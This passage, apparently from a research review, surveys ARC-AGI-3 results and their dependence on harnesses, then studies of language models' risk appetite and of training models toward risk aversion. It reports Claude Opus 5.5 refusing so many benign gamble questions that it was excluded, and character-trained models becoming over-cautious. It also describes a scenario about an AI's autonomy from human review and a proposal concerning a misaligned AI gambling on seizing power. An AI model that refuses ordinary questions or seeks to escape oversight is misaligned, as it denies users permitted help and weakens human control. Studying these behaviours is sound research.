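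In March 2026, the best verified score on the semi-private games, which are not open to the public, was 0.51%. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. But Claude Haiku 5.5 scored only 2.8% in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8%.

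#### What the harness adds

Astra's two scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what information it retains. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model retains only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
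|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Changing the harness raised scores by 36 to 60 points and almost eliminated the effect of reasoning effort. A likely reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the same rules again.

Harnesses have also caused disputes over rankings. OpenAI argued that with two additional settings, GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that are available to all users, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings can make comparisons between companies uneven. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore reflects both the model and its harness.

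#### Few actions or wide coverage?

Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This is evidence that it learns quickly from what it tries, but not that it explores widely. On the cliff grid, the edge route uses the fewest moves but misses most of the map. Zigzagging through every column takes almost three times as many moves but covers the whole map, so an agent that did this would be better prepared if the goal moved.

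An agent can save actions by relying on another agent's exploration. In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Bedi (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42 using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Its score reflects both how well it used those manuals and anything it discovered itself.

The high scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the failures in the other studies mostly come from different models. Claude Opus 4.7, which re-tested too much in Wellocate, scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. None of the other studies tested GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not show that these models explore too little.

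GPT-6.1 Sol, the most recent OpenAI model in those studies, still picked a worse candidate than the simple rule did on Wellocate's artificial landscape. But Wellocate gave each model only a record of its orders and readings, and kept none of the model's reasoning from one round to the next. Astra lost more than a third of its ARC-AGI-3 score when it could carry forward only its own notes. Karim and Keon note that an agent with tools or a better memory might divide its measurements differently.

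## How much risk do language models accept?

The simplest way to measure a language model's risk appetite is to describe a gamble and ask whether the model would take it. The question states the odds, so the model can't choose a risky option because it doesn't know them. Other tests have the model invest money, bet repeatedly or steer through hazards. These are closer to what agents do in practice, but the model may take a risk because it misjudges the danger.

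### Stated gambles

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked about each amount 50 times and estimated a model's certainty equivalent from where it switched to the sure amount. A risk-neutral model that always takes the sure amount when both options are worth 10 tokens on average switches between 9 and 10, so it scores about 9.5.

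A real preference should survive rewording. The researchers therefore measured two kinds of stability, both in tokens, with lower values meaning a more stable model:

- **Sampling stability** is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the same prompt is repeated.
- **Perturbation stability** is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt. Some versions changed the order of the options or the answer format. Another 37 rephrased the text, and 31 added a sentence that should not matter, such as a warning that a financial advisor would review the answer.

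GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 had sampling values below 0.04, and most rewordings left their choices unchanged. Claude Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. Its sampling value was 0.31, and its certainty equivalent moved by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures show the reverse.)

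Consistency is a broader test of whether the preference holds when the decision itself changes. In one test, the researchers changed who would receive the tokens. These are the certainty equivalents for five of the nine models:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
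| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

Higher stakes also made some models more cautious. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up 10% of a gamble's expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would give up nothing at $10 and about 8% at $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so poor arithmetic can't explain the change. A trial with small sums would therefore understate how cautious these models are with large ones.

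The researchers also wrote 13 realistic scenarios. In one, an AI system chooses between making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a coin flip that would let it make either 80 or 10. Opus 5 took the 14, arguing that it should not maximise its own autonomy. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the options by expected value alone. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios, while most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them.

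### Why newer models are closer to risk-neutral

The certainty equivalent of the 20-token gamble was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Newer models were also more consistent across contexts. The context shifted the choices of Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 21 tests, GPT-4o in 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13. It shifted their successors' choices in at most one test, which concerned a pension fund's investments.

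Mikaelson and colleagues attribute both trends to expected-value calculation, which gives the same answer regardless of the question's wording. In support of this, early GPT models were closer to neutral when they reasoned before answering or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier.

But most older models could already calculate expected value. In 13,538 choices that went against expected value, most models stated an expected value at least 93% of the time, and it was rarely wrong. GPT-4o was an exception, stating one only 52% of the time. The main change is that newer models act on the result more often. Among GPT answers that followed expected value, the share that ignored the scenario altogether rose from 35% to 93%. This evidence again depends on taking the models' written explanations at face value.

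GLM-5.2 went against the trend, departing from expected value more often than its predecessor. Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% when the sure option did. Because its refusal rate depended on the order of the options, the rate is weak evidence of the model's risk appetite.

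### Separating belief from preference

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked models to rate the danger of a situation from 0 to 100 and also recorded what they did. Comparing decisions at the same rated danger helps to distinguish a model that accepts a risk from one that doesn't notice it. There were three tasks:

- steering a drone through obstacles while a hidden wind pushes it off course
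- deciding how urgently a patient needs care
- dividing a portfolio among assets of low, medium and high volatility.

The researchers sorted decisions into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive), and estimated each model's average category E(x) at every level of rated danger x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model's risk attitude is the area under this curve,

∫₀¹ E(x) dx

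For example, a model scores 3 if its decisions fall steadily from 5 when it estimates no danger to 1 when it estimates the most danger. A model whose decisions fall steadily from 4 to 1 over the same range scores 2.5, so it is more cautious given the same estimates of danger.

Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding a model after seeing the results makes agreement look stronger, but if the orders were random, the chance that any five of the six models would agree across all three tasks would still be at most 1 in 2,400. How strongly a model's decisions responded to rated danger was less consistent across tasks.

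One hundred people who did the same tasks ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models fell within a narrow band. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment training pushes models toward an average attitude, but they did not test this. Some of the difference is due to sample size. If attitudes follow a bell curve, six people drawn at random would span only about half the range of 100.

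The drone test also doesn't fully separate belief from preference. Models rated the drone's surroundings after the flight, so a bad flight could have raised the rating. The test's score also counts up-and-down moves in the wind as caution, although some may have been needed to get around an obstacle.

### Training a model to be risk-averse

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* tests whether developers can choose a model's risk appetite. Its motivation is a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill that a misaligned but risk-averse AI might accept modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on seizing far more. The target is constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), in which an amount x has the utility

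u(x) = −exp(−αx)

and the agent picks the option with the highest average utility. "Constant" means that the agent's existing wealth doesn't matter. Adding the same sum to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

The paper uses α = 0.01 per dollar. Suppose an agent with this α can take a sure $3,000 or a 10% chance of $100,000. Winning nothing has a utility of −1 and winning $100,000 has a utility of almost zero, so the gamble's expected utility is about −0.9. The sure $3,000 also has a utility of almost zero, so the agent takes the $3,000. The gamble's certainty equivalent is −100 ln 0.9, or about $10.54, although its average payoff is $10,000.

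The researchers described this attitude in twelve constitutions, which are short first-person accounts of a model's character. All twelve share eight core traits, including the formula and a warning against turning down clearly good bets. They differ in three ways:

- whether they state the traits as identity ("I am risk-averse") or as procedures
- whether they include zero, two or four worked examples
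- whether they list values along the utility curve.

Three control constitutions describe a risk-neutral agent, a risk-seeking agent and an enthusiast for a small town's mineral collection.

The researchers trained Qwen and Gemma models in two sizes each, ranging from 9 to 31 billion parameters. Each model wrote answers to open-ended prompts about uncertain decisions, and training made its answers more like those of a copy that had the constitution in its instructions. No training prompt offered a choice between two options with numerical probabilities, so the format of the main tests was new to the models.

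Both Gemma models became almost as risk-averse as copies given the constitution, while the Qwen models improved much less. In Gemma, risk aversion transferred strongly from money to GPU hours, but more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The weak transfer to a user's money is not clearly a failure, because under the constitutions the model should follow the user's risk preferences.

Other tests changed the format, for example by describing the odds in words or having the model act through a software tool. On these tests, the best character-trained Qwen models made the CARA choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on menus of gambles. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of character training because they come from the best of twelve versions. For Gemma, direct training did as well or better.

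Some models became too cautious. A model that always chose the safer option could score well on the main tests, so the researchers added one set of gambles that a CARA agent should accept and another close to its point of indifference. On the second set, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was over-cautious every time. Training also made all four models favor immediate rewards more.

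### Do described gambles predict risk taken in action?

In practice, an agent may have to learn the odds from experience and decide again after every result. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested the effect of learning odds from outcomes by giving 20 models and 360 people the same gambles with either stated odds or a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason, stayed close to expected value in both formats. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and most of the open reasoning models moved much further from it when they saw only outcomes. The study used variations on only three pairs of gambles, and the models read the outcomes instead of producing them by acting.

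Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, studied repeated decisions with a simulated slot machine. Each bet has a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so it loses 10% on average. A model starts with $100 and can stop at any time. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B increasing control over its bets:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
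|---|---|
| Stake set at $70 | 2% |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to the whole balance | 80% |

A question about a single gamble would not reveal this difference, which appears only when the model can choose a new stake after a loss. But bankruptcy is an imperfect measure of risk appetite. Losing a $70 stake leaves only $30, which may be why play usually stopped after such a loss. A model may also keep betting because it hasn't calculated that the game loses money.

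Lee and colleagues also ran an investment task that measures appetite for risk more directly, because its most and least variable gambles had the same average loss. Models chose the most variable gamble about 26–32% of the time, but asking them to set their own profit goal raised this to 38–42%. All six models in the study are older than the newest models Mikaelson and colleagues tested.

A model that bets high may be risk-neutral rather than fond of risk. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people bet more as the odds improved, while two of the models bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds. If the odds are better than even, betting as much as possible gives the highest average return, so a risk-neutral agent would bet about as much as these two models did.

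#### The balloon task

In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a player earns money for each pump of a balloon but loses it all if the balloon bursts before the player stops. If the balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from 1 to 128, a player who plans to stop after k pumps earns on average

k(1 − k/128)

times the payment per pump. A risk-neutral player stops after 64, earning 32 payments on average and bursting half the balloons. A player who stops after 32 earns 24 but bursts only a quarter. *CogBench* (2024) adapted the task for language models, with ten balloons of each of three kinds. The chance of bursting on the first pump was 1/8, 1/32 or 1/128, depending on the kind.

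In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared the balloon task and a similar card game with questionnaires about personality and risk. They shifted the internal activity of four small open models along directions associated with risk-taking. Directions based on descriptions of personality or risk-taking changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their choices in the games in none of 40 tests. Directions based on a model's own choices in one game changed its choices in that game in all 16 tests, but had only 7% as much effect in the other game.

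A model's description of itself is therefore a poor guide to its choices, and risk-taking in one game may not carry over to another. However, each game required a single decision rather than a series of pumps, and answering a questionnaire differs from choosing whether to take a stated gamble.

There is little direct evidence on whether a model's choices between stated gambles predict its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences estimated from dedicated questions did not consistently explain choices in strategic games, but those preferences concerned competing goals, not risk. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025), agents that could recognise a danger often failed to act safely. They failed to use what they knew, which does not necessarily mean that they preferred risk. None of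 these studies compared a model's certainty equivalents with the risks that the same model took over many steps. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what agents do.

The balloon task would allow such a check. Suppose a model values a coin flip for 20 tokens at 8 tokens. If it has constant absolute risk aversion, its α is about 0.041 per token. If each pump earns one token, it should then stop after about 38 pumps instead of 64. Researchers could tell the model the odds of a burst, let it pump one step at a time and see how close it comes to 38.
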